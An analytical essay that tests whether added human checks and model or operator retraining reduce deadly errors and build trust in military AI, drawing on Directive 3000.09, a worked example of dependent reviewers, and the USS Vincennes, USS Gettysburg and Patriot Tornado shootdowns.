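# Do More Human Controls and Retraining Make Military AI Safer and More Trusted?

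## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Armed forces have automated parts of finding and attacking targets for decades. Air-defence systems can classify an approaching aircraft and fire on it with little human input, and missiles steer themselves. Newer software, called decision-support systems, analyses data and recommends what to strike, leaving the formal decision to a person. Sometimes these systems make mistakes and the wrong people die. Officials then usually add human checks, so that more people, or more senior ones, review the machine's output before anyone fires. They also use retraining, in which engineers fit the AI model again on new or corrected data (model retraining) or instructors give the system's users further instruction, in new ways or on new cases (operator retraining).

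People expect more human controls and retraining to reduce military AI's errors and increase trust in it. The latest event to prompt this expectation was the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, early in the 2026 war. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 NOTUS news article, attributed the strike to reportedly outdated data.

### The claim at its strongest

There are good reasons to expect more human controls and retraining to make military AI safer and more trusted. A person can bring in knowledge the software never had, such as that a market moves to a certain street on Fridays. Each additional check applies to whatever the previous one let through, so even a mediocre reviewer removes some of the remaining errors. Retraining can remove a known fault from every copy of the software at once. People also tend to be more willing to rely on a machine they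 can stop.

Militaries may also be better placed than most employers to carry this out. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that they can shape how their people use a system through testing, doctrine and rigorous training, and that they often have decades of experience with complex automation under pressure. Kahn is otherwise a critic of the claim, and argues in the same essay that simply placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

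Some supporters of human control have a reason that does not depend on error rates at all. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said in a statement that NOTUS quoted. On that view a person should decide even if the person catches nothing, because somebody has to answer for the killing. That is a moral position, and counting errors cannot settle it. The claim about errors and trust is different, since evidence can bear it out or refute it. It has four parts:

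1. Adding human checks reduces deadly errors.
2. Retraining the model reduces deadly errors.
3. Retraining the operators reduces deadly errors.
4. Extra checks, model retraining and operator retraining all raise trust in the system.

Any one of these could be true without the others. They are hard to tell apart in real cases because a military that has just hit the wrong target may well change its software, rules and training together. Deadly errors are also rare, and a year without one may only mean that crews had few occasions to fire. The cleanest evidence would be the catch rate (the share of the system's errors that a human check detects and stops) measured before and after a single change.

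Testing the claim also requires a definition of error. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, provides a usable one in its term "unintended engagement", which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive lists many possible causes of system failure, including human error, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Retraining a system on new images will not stop jamming, and a human reviewer is unlikely to catch a coding mistake that leaves the screen looking normal.

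### Kinds of human control

Much military automation works under supervisory control, in which a machine does the task while a person sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed. A system with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether from doubt or because something else needed attention. The attack then goes ahead if the human is on the loop, but not if the human is in the loop.

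The Pentagon's categories are similar to these but not identical. Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This is roughly a human in the loop, although the category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that home in by themselves after launch. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but operators can step in and end the engagement, so they are on the loop. The directive's broader term, autonomous weapon system, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated.

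Decision-support systems fit awkwardly into this scheme. A person already makes the formal decision by design, so a promise to keep a human in the loop adds nothing. A commander can add a second reviewer, assign a more senior one, allow more time per target or provide better information. The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on whether that person is an independent check, meaning someone who uses different information or methods and so does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

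More human control does not always make a system safer. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 jets launched by catapult from US Navy carriers. The flight computer sets the precise angle the aircraft needs to clear the deck, and manual correction makes errors and crashes more likely. The Navy therefore tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick and watch the launch closely, though they remain responsible for it. Unlike identifying a target in a city, a catapult launch is a narrow task repeated many times, so the example shows only that the benefit of human intervention depends on the task.

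### Relying too much, relying too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the two forms that researchers usually distinguish. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the machine raised no alert.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives civilian examples of both. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement, because officials trusted the system's figures despite substantial evidence to the contrary. The omission example is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film, and the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from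 a bright sky.

Tesla's later response looks much like the military remedy. After regulators had examined nearly a thousand crashes, the company recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver's attention. The update came with no training or certification, and drivers could ignore some of its safety features. By April 2024 the regulator had opened a new investigation that covered the update. At the time of writing, Kahn and colleagues judged the update's effect unclear.

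Complacency is related to automation bias, but it means checking an automated system less often than its failures require. A complacent reviewer may have good judgement but never apply it because they don't open the file. A rule that makes reviewers open every file might fix complacency without reducing automation bias, since someone can read the whole file and still defer to the machine's conclusion.

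Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of machine advice that is better than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that it can do as much harm as automation bias. They also point out that a user cannot have strong automation bias and strong algorithm aversion at the same time, but can have neither. Training that makes people more suspicious of the machine could therefore reduce automation bias while increasing algorithm aversion, and a study that measured only automation bias would make that training look successful.

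Calibrated trust falls between too much trust and too little, and matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. The word "trust" is contested when applied to software. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, note that traditional definitions assume some belief in the other party's goodwill, which a targeting program does not have. They instead treat trust as positive expectations about how the system will behave.

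On that definition, more trust is not always better. A system might identify 98% of vehicles correctly in open desert but only 70% in a town. An operator who trusts it equally in both places will trust it too much or too little in at least one of them, and if the operator's trust rises in town, they will accept more bad recommendations. A rise in trust after retraining is an improvement only if reliability also rose in the same conditions, and a fall in trust after an accident may be appropriate.

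It also matters whose trust is meant. Balis and O’Neill list operators, commanders, political leaders and the public, and these groups see different things. A second signature on each strike may reassure a parliament without changing the catch rate. Balis and O’Neill describe insisting on "meaningful human control" as the traditional way to create confidence in military AI, but they reject it as inadequate. In their view, more oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse, and trust depends more on training, command structures and the institution around the machine. They argue from interviews and existing literature, with no measurements of their own. Their paper builds on an earlier report by the defence company QinetiQ, and its goal is the wider adoption of AI.

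### How official policy rests on the claim

All four parts of the claim have a counterpart in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. For human checks, a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. For the model, testing must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system's algorithms on new data. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior review, officials must also verify that its makers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. For operators, the services certify that they have been trained in what the system can do, and periodically review that training. Testing, training and doctrine together are supposed to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adaptive enemy.

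In places the directive is more careful than the claim. After any change to a system, testers must make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, a rule that makes sense only if a fix can break something else. Confidence in a system must come partly from realistic testing, so an operator's presence is not enough. The 2023 text sets no numerical standards, such as a catch rate that a human check must reach or a tolerable error rate. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for developing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

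The central phrase has no agreed definition either. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. That reason is fair, but the vagueness leaves investigators without a fixed standard for deciding whether human judgement was adequate in a particular strike.

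Public descriptions of the policy claim more human control than the policy requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop." The phrase does not appear in the 2023 text, nor did it appear in earlier Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The directive even exempts some on-the-loop weapons from its special senior review, including systems that defend ships and bases against missiles arriving too fast or in too great a number for an operator to approve each shot.

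On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. On July 24, Tan described the review as still under way, so the 2023 text is the relevant version for events up to that summer. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. In a letter to the defence secretary, he asked how the new version would prevent fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake (Gallego, 2026).

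Another dispute concerns which systems the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition depends on a function, selecting and engaging targets, but that people still read it as a rule about drones and munitions. As a result, software that picks targets and directs other weapons escapes the testing and review that the weapons themselves must undergo. Members of Congress have tried to close that gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. NOTUS found that the Senate's version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment." Like the directive, which uses the same phrase, the Senate's version does not spell out what that judgement would look like.

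Other governments use similar formulas. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in a 2024 British rulebook and "meaningful human control" in a September 2025 joint statement by 42 states. Two international texts also recognize that the human safeguard can itself fail. The first is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. In a passage that Kahn and colleagues quote in their 2026 paper, it calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias." The second is a May 2025 draft text by a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, which calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible. Neither passage specifies which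 measures work, and policy is ahead of the evidence, particularly on operator retraining. Kahn and colleagues observe that states are still trying to find out what works, and that few researchers have studied how soldiers behave with these systems.

### An invented example with numbers

An example with invented figures shows how one part of the claim can undo another. A decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong targets stops 16 and leaves 4. In general, if the system makes E errors and a check catches a share c of them, E × (1 − c) errors remain.

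The stacking argument is strongest when the checks are independent. A second reviewer with the same 80% catch rate would then stop 80% of the 4 that the first let through, leaving 0.8.

But the 4 errors that reach the second reviewer are not a random sample, because one trained person has already missed them. If both reviewers study the same image and look up the building in the same outdated database, they will tend to miss the same errors. Specialists in human reliability call this dependence. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear power plants gives a formula for each of five levels of dependence. In these formulas, p is the chance that the second person would miss an error when working independently, which is 0.2 here.

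| Dependence between reviewers | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | Wrong targets left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | p = 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 = 0.24 | about 1.0 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 ≈ 0.31 | about 1.3 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 = 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Complete | 1 | 4 |

With high dependence, the second reviewer stops 1.6 wrong strikes instead of 3.2. The formulas rest on expert judgement about plant crews, so they illustrate a mechanism but cannot forecast what would happen in a targeting cell. They also assume that the first reviewer works as hard as when working alone. If each reviewer instead counts on the other and both catch rates fall to 60%, the first leaves 8 errors. With high dependence, the second misses 70% of those, so 5.6 wrong targets go through, compared with 4 for one attentive reviewer.

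Retraining the model can backfire in the same way. In the single-reviewer example, suppose retraining halves the system's errors from 20 to 10. If the reviewer still catches 80% of them, only 2 wrong targets get through, down from 4. But people tend to watch a reliable system less closely, and if the catch rate drops to 50%, 5 get through. Retraining therefore reduces wrong strikes in this example only if the catch rate stays above 60%. Operators who see half as many mistakes may well report more trust in the system, even when more of its mistakes end in a strike.

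A drop in the catch rate does not prove that reviewers have become careless, though, because retraining may remove the easy errors. Suppose any alert reviewer would spot 16 of the original 20 errors, and the other 4 were nearly invisible. If retraining removes 10 of the obvious ones, the reviewer catches the remaining 6 and misses the same 4. The catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, even though the reviewer is just as alert and the number of wrong strikes is unchanged.

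Operator retraining changes the other term of the formula, the catch rate. Raising it from 80% to 90% leaves 2 of 20 errors uncaught, the same number that would remain if the system made half as many errors and the reviewer still caught 80%.

These calculations leave out the 980 valid targets. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of them blocks 49. A second reviewer with the same rejection rate blocks about 47 more, while stopping 3.2 wrong strikes if the check is independent or 1.6 if dependence is high. Rejecting every target would prevent all wrong strikes, but Directive 3000.09 defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and says this does not mean "never engaging targets." The harm from a wrong rejection depends on the target. A crew can look at a warehouse again the next day, but an air-defence crew that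 wrongly dismisses an incoming missile may not have time to check again.

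## The USS Vincennes and the Navy's retraining programme

Aegis is a US Navy ship-defence system that links a long-range radar to computers, display screens and missile launchers. It tracks many aircraft and missiles at once, shares the tracking data with other ships and guides missiles to their targets. The Navy built it for crews who may have only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

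Aegis has several settings that determine how much it does automatically, which Kahn and colleagues list in their 2024 report. In the most manual one, a sailor examines each radar track and labels it friend, unknown or hostile. The crew can instead let Aegis assign the labels, using preset rules about location, speed, course and transponder replies. In another setting, Aegis picks out threatening targets but leaves the firing to a person. In the most automated setting, Aegis fires at anything that meets set parameters unless someone stops it, which puts the human on the loop.

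Navy training and doctrine favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The US Army, by contrast, trusted its similar Patriot system by default. The Navy favoured human decisions partly because it doubted the equipment. A 1991 training manual warned crews that the device for querying transponders might be faulty. But the same manual did not always tell crews to hold fire, and a crew that had little time and no correct transponder reply had to assume that the contact was an enemy.

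### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The main record is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments. Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with the second-by-second data Aegis had recorded on tape.

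The Vincennes had been firing on Iranian gunboats since 10:13 a.m. Iranian time. At 10:17, Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas. Iran's air force also used the airport. Aegis detected the airliner at a range of 47 nautical miles. As the aircraft crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy".

The first serious mistake concerned Flight 655's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft use Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles hit, and the Aegis tapes recorded no other code from it. The ship's identification supervisor was also using a separate readout, which picked up replies only from a zone that he had to move by hand to follow the aircraft he had selected. He left the zone near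 Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, on a day when atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far. The readout showed him Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that this reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuit.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator on the Vincennes had a sailor look for the aircraft in the published flight schedule. The sailor found no match, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

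At 10:21 the Vincennes told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that it would fire on an Iranian F-14 at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time, a crew member who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge this. The Vincennes sent repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress channel. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

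Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to confirm it was a fighter. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, an officer's assistant, began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although it was still climbing. Rogers decided to fire within 20 to 30 seconds of the first such report, and two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship.

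The table compares the Aegis data with what crew members reported at the time or remembered afterwards.

| Moment | Aegis data | Crew reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:20, identification | Mode III code 6760 only | Mode II code 1100, "possible F-14" |
| 10:23, about 15 miles away | 11,000 feet and climbing | One operator recalled 7,700 feet |
| 10:24, missile launch at 10 miles | 12,950 feet and climbing | Operators recalled about 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

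Some of the false memories may have formed after the launch. Fogarty traced one operator's figure of 7,800 feet to a real reading taken 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. The recollections therefore cannot show how many people had misread the altitude before Rogers fired.

### How the displays contributed

The captain and his senior officers watched four large screens that could not show altitude in real time. They had to read it from a smaller readout on their own consoles, which gave a number but did not indicate whether it was rising or falling. Rogers did not normally use his readout, and his large screen was set to the gunboat battle. His chief air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him. Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing, but the adviser passed on the false report without checking. The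 adviser said he had "no reason to doubt" the sailors who had reported it.

Nobody has settled why the coordinator reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that he was so convinced an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling.

A third theory concerns the numbers Aegis gives to tracks. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed this to 4131 to match the number used by USS Sides, a nearby frigate. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for an update on 4474 would have received the altitude of the wrong aircraft. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between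 two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not exclude Dotterway's version. His timeline lists an operator on the Vincennes calling up track 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away.

### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and "identified the aircraft in question as a civilian aircraft ascending from launch." The tapes confirm that it recorded the ascent, but the U.S. Department of Defense investigation does not support the claim that it identified a civilian aircraft. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which was still a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not even tell how large a contact was. The Mode III code fitted an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes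 followed commercial routes. The crew assigned the labels in the system, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

Aegis held correct data that pointed towards an airliner but did not prove it. Trusting the machine more would have been the obvious remedy if it had identified the aircraft and the crew had overruled it. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Crowe doubted that removing the F-14 label would have changed much, since the crew would still have faced an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft.

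The adviser trusted his colleagues, so he never looked at the correct altitude. Kahn et al. present this as a case of bias against automation, but someone with algorithm aversion would have seen the correct altitude and rejected it.

### Many human checks, little independence

Rogers had to turn a key before the missiles could launch, so there was a human in the loop. Several other people had also reviewed the threat, but their judgments were not all independent, which was also the problem in the invented example. Rogers relied on his adviser, who relied on the coordinator and the identification supervisor. Less, the regional commander, had no live data link and could not verify the ship's reports. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe was unsure whether they had reached that view independently.

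The crew of the Sides, 18 miles away, came closest to an independent check. They were watching the same aircraft on their own radar. Their captain judged it was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship, and two of his crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims. The published timeline includes no message telling the Vincennes of either judgement.

An extra layer of supervision probably made matters worse. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer into an advisory post beside him, which left the ship's regular coordinating post to a less experienced officer who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist concluded that this had removed a double check on the air-tracking team's reports. The adviser also had to describe the sea and air battles to headquarters by radio, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself.

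The senior officers disagreed about how much checking was reasonable. Crist thought that the false report of a descent might have been pivotal, and gave the adviser a letter of censure for not confirming it. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive. He argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle, and on his recommendation the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he spent most of that time fighting the gunboats.

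### Retraining and new displays

Fogarty recommended no punishments. He proposed research into stress, a review of how the Navy trained operators to use the transponder equipment, and exercises in which some target drones would imitate airliners. He also asked the Navy to consider displaying altitude on the large screens and making the transponder readout follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

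The Navy's research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), responded to two opposite mistakes, according to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). In 1987 the captain of USS Stark had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet because he thought it was harmless, and the jet's attack killed members of his crew. Training that just made officers slower to fire might prevent another Vincennes but would make another Stark more likely.

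In early simulator tests, experienced officers made mistakes much like those on the Vincennes. They mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat when new information contradicted it. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes displays designed to prevent such errors. An arrow shows whether an aircraft is climbing, level or descending, and a graph shows its past movements. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment and any assumptions behind it. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers, so the displays were meant to improve human control without adding another approval step.

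Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the displays with eight expert teams, each centred on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons. Every team ran four simulated peacekeeping missions, two with the usual displays alone and two with the new displays added. The missions included many aircraft and ships whose identity or intent was unclear. The researchers varied the order of the conditions so that practice would not favour either one.

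With the new displays, the teams sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more critical contacts early on, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new displays 66% of the time. The researchers could not measure the effect of each display separately, so the experiment does not show how much the altitude arrow would help. Taking more action against real threats also does not mean firing at fewer airliners. The researchers thought the displays had also contributed to greater confidence, which is not the same as calibrated trust.

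The other half of TADMUS was training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a condensed course of about five and a half hours. Students began with computer lessons on making decisions under heavy workload and with ambiguous information. A half-hour workshop then taught them to recognise good and bad teamwork, including how well people shared information, supported one another and took the initiative. Next, each team fought a simulated battle and used a replay to compare its decisions with what had happened. After a second battle, the student playing the captain led a discussion in which team members had to recall specific things they had done well or badly.

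Johnston and colleagues reported that earlier TADMUS experiments had found separate benefits from the training and the displays. Most of the training experiments used teams of three or five people. A final experiment was to test the training and the new displays together. Eight six-person teams would get both, while eight others would use the ordinary simulator. All the participants were Navy officers on a department-head course, and each team would face four 30-minute battles in the Persian Gulf. Raters would score whether and when the teams took the required actions, and how well they worked together. The researchers would also measure mental workload and track the eyes of the tactical action officers.

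By the time of the 1999 paper, only four teams had finished. The design also made it hard to tell what retraining alone would achieve, because no group was due to receive only the training, although five teams had tried the displays without it. Getting raters to agree on the teams' scores had also been a major challenge.

All the improvements these two papers report occurred in simulators. A simulator can reproduce confusing radar tracks and time pressure, but not the fear of being killed. On the Vincennes, one gun jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles. A later project adapted the teamwork training for instructors to use aboard ships, which shows that the Navy found it useful enough to adopt, but not that crews made fewer mistakes at sea.

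### The USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to American Homefront Project (2025). The jet's two crew members ejected and suffered minor injuries. The ship's crew had mistaken two F/A-18s for cruise missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online. The ship's crew fired at both jets and narrowly missed the second. They also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

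As in 1988, the crew was already under pressure. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the cruiser's carrier strike group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier. A few hours before the incident, the group had launched its first attack on the Houthis, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Investigators found "material deficiencies" in two systems that help distinguish friends from enemies, Task & Purpose reported. One queries transponders, and the other shares the positions and identities of friendly units. The strike group had also had fewer training opportunities than expected before it deployed, which made it harder for the cruiser and the carrier's aircraft to work together. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025)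 described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Commanders recognised the danger too late to call "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

The U.S. Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough to stop it. Someone on the Vincennes had raised the possibility of a commercial flight, but the warning had no effect. TADMUS later taught teams to support one another and take the initiative, yet the Navy found much the same weakness 36 years after the Vincennes.

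This does not prove that the training was ineffective, because the Gettysburg's crew may never have received it or may not have practised it enough. It does show a practical limit of operator retraining, because the Navy has to keep teaching these skills as crews change, and a ship that deploys in a hurry may miss the relevant exercises. The Vincennes itself left early and skipped two exercises that ships normally completed before joining the Middle East force, although Fogarty judged its crew adequately trained.

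The equipment faults also limit how much an extra human check could have helped, because a second officer relying on the same faulty identification data might well have made the same mistake. Someone in contact with the returning pilots could have provided a more independent check, but that would have required the cruiser and the air wing to work together well, and investigators found they did not.

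### Ding's argument about software development

Ding argues that many of the causes of such accidents arise years earlier, when contractors design the software, whereas most official accounts focus on the crew. The US military has traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which developers set the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Operators give most of their feedback near the end, when major changes are expensive and difficult.

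In Ding's account, late feedback leads to accidents in three ways. Operators get confusing displays, developers miss dangers they would have found if they had known how people would use the system, and when testing does reveal a problem, it may be too late to fix it.

The Vincennes is one of Ding's main examples. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it, but RCA did not include one. Jaffe says the Navy reviewed the written software requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours, far too little time to design a good interface. Ding also cites a government audit, published three weeks after the shooting, that found serious limitations in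 how the Navy had tested Aegis. Crews could often guess when a test attack was coming and from which direction.

Ding contrasts his argument with two older theories. According to normal accidents theory, disasters are inevitable in systems that are very complex and leave little time to correct mistakes. Research on high-reliability organisations suggests that experienced staff and a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding thinks both neglect the contractors. He believes even a very well-trained crew could have struggled with the Vincennes's displays, and by the time sailors could train on Aegis, it was too late to correct its basic design.

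The argument is persuasive about the altitude display, because Jaffe had asked for almost the same feature that Crowe recommended after 290 people died. But Jaffe was recalling this decades later, and a better display would not have corrected the false F-14 report or given Rogers more time. Ding's other cases are the Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003, a 2017 collision involving the destroyer USS John McCain, and the 2021 Kabul airlift, in which the Air Force used software it had developed in repeated rounds. Four American cases cannot establish how often late feedback causes harm, though they can illustrate how it does. The Gettysburg fits the theory less clearly, since poor maintenance can cause equipment faults as easily as poor design can.

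The history of the altitude display after 1988 supports Ding's point about late changes. In 1996, eight years after Crowe's recommendation, Morrison and colleagues wrote that officers using conventional systems still had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

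## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq and the fixes that followed

Patriot, the US Army's counterpart to Aegis, is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with guided missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Commanders then added a human check to prevent this kind of mistake, but eleven days after the first shootdown, Patriot shot down an American F/A-18.

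Each battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for its crew. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and in Iraq a US-led air operations centre controlled air defence as a whole.

### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's software classifies the objects on the radar and ranks the threats, but an operator must approve each launch (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless an operator stops it (a human "on the loop"). In either mode, an operator can still abort a missile in flight.

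John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes its automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. Operators can let the software carry out an engagement or halt it, but they have few "decision leverage points" at which they can influence the steps in between.

An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system from the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Heavy automation made sense for Safeguard because little else flies that high and a nuclear war would have justified great risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly jets also fly and the chance of mistaking one for an enemy missile is much greater. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it could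 not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

The Army turned to automation because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Outside scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped, and Hawley heard of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, eventually published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) in *The Human Side of Automation*, but his warning had no effect. By 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default, according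 to a 2024 report by Kahn and colleagues for CSET, a Georgetown research centre.

### The British Tornado

Late on March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and fired after querying the jet's transponder and getting no reply.

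The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado matched them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the simpler, unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used, so it could not try them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

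US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board put more weight on the crew's training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

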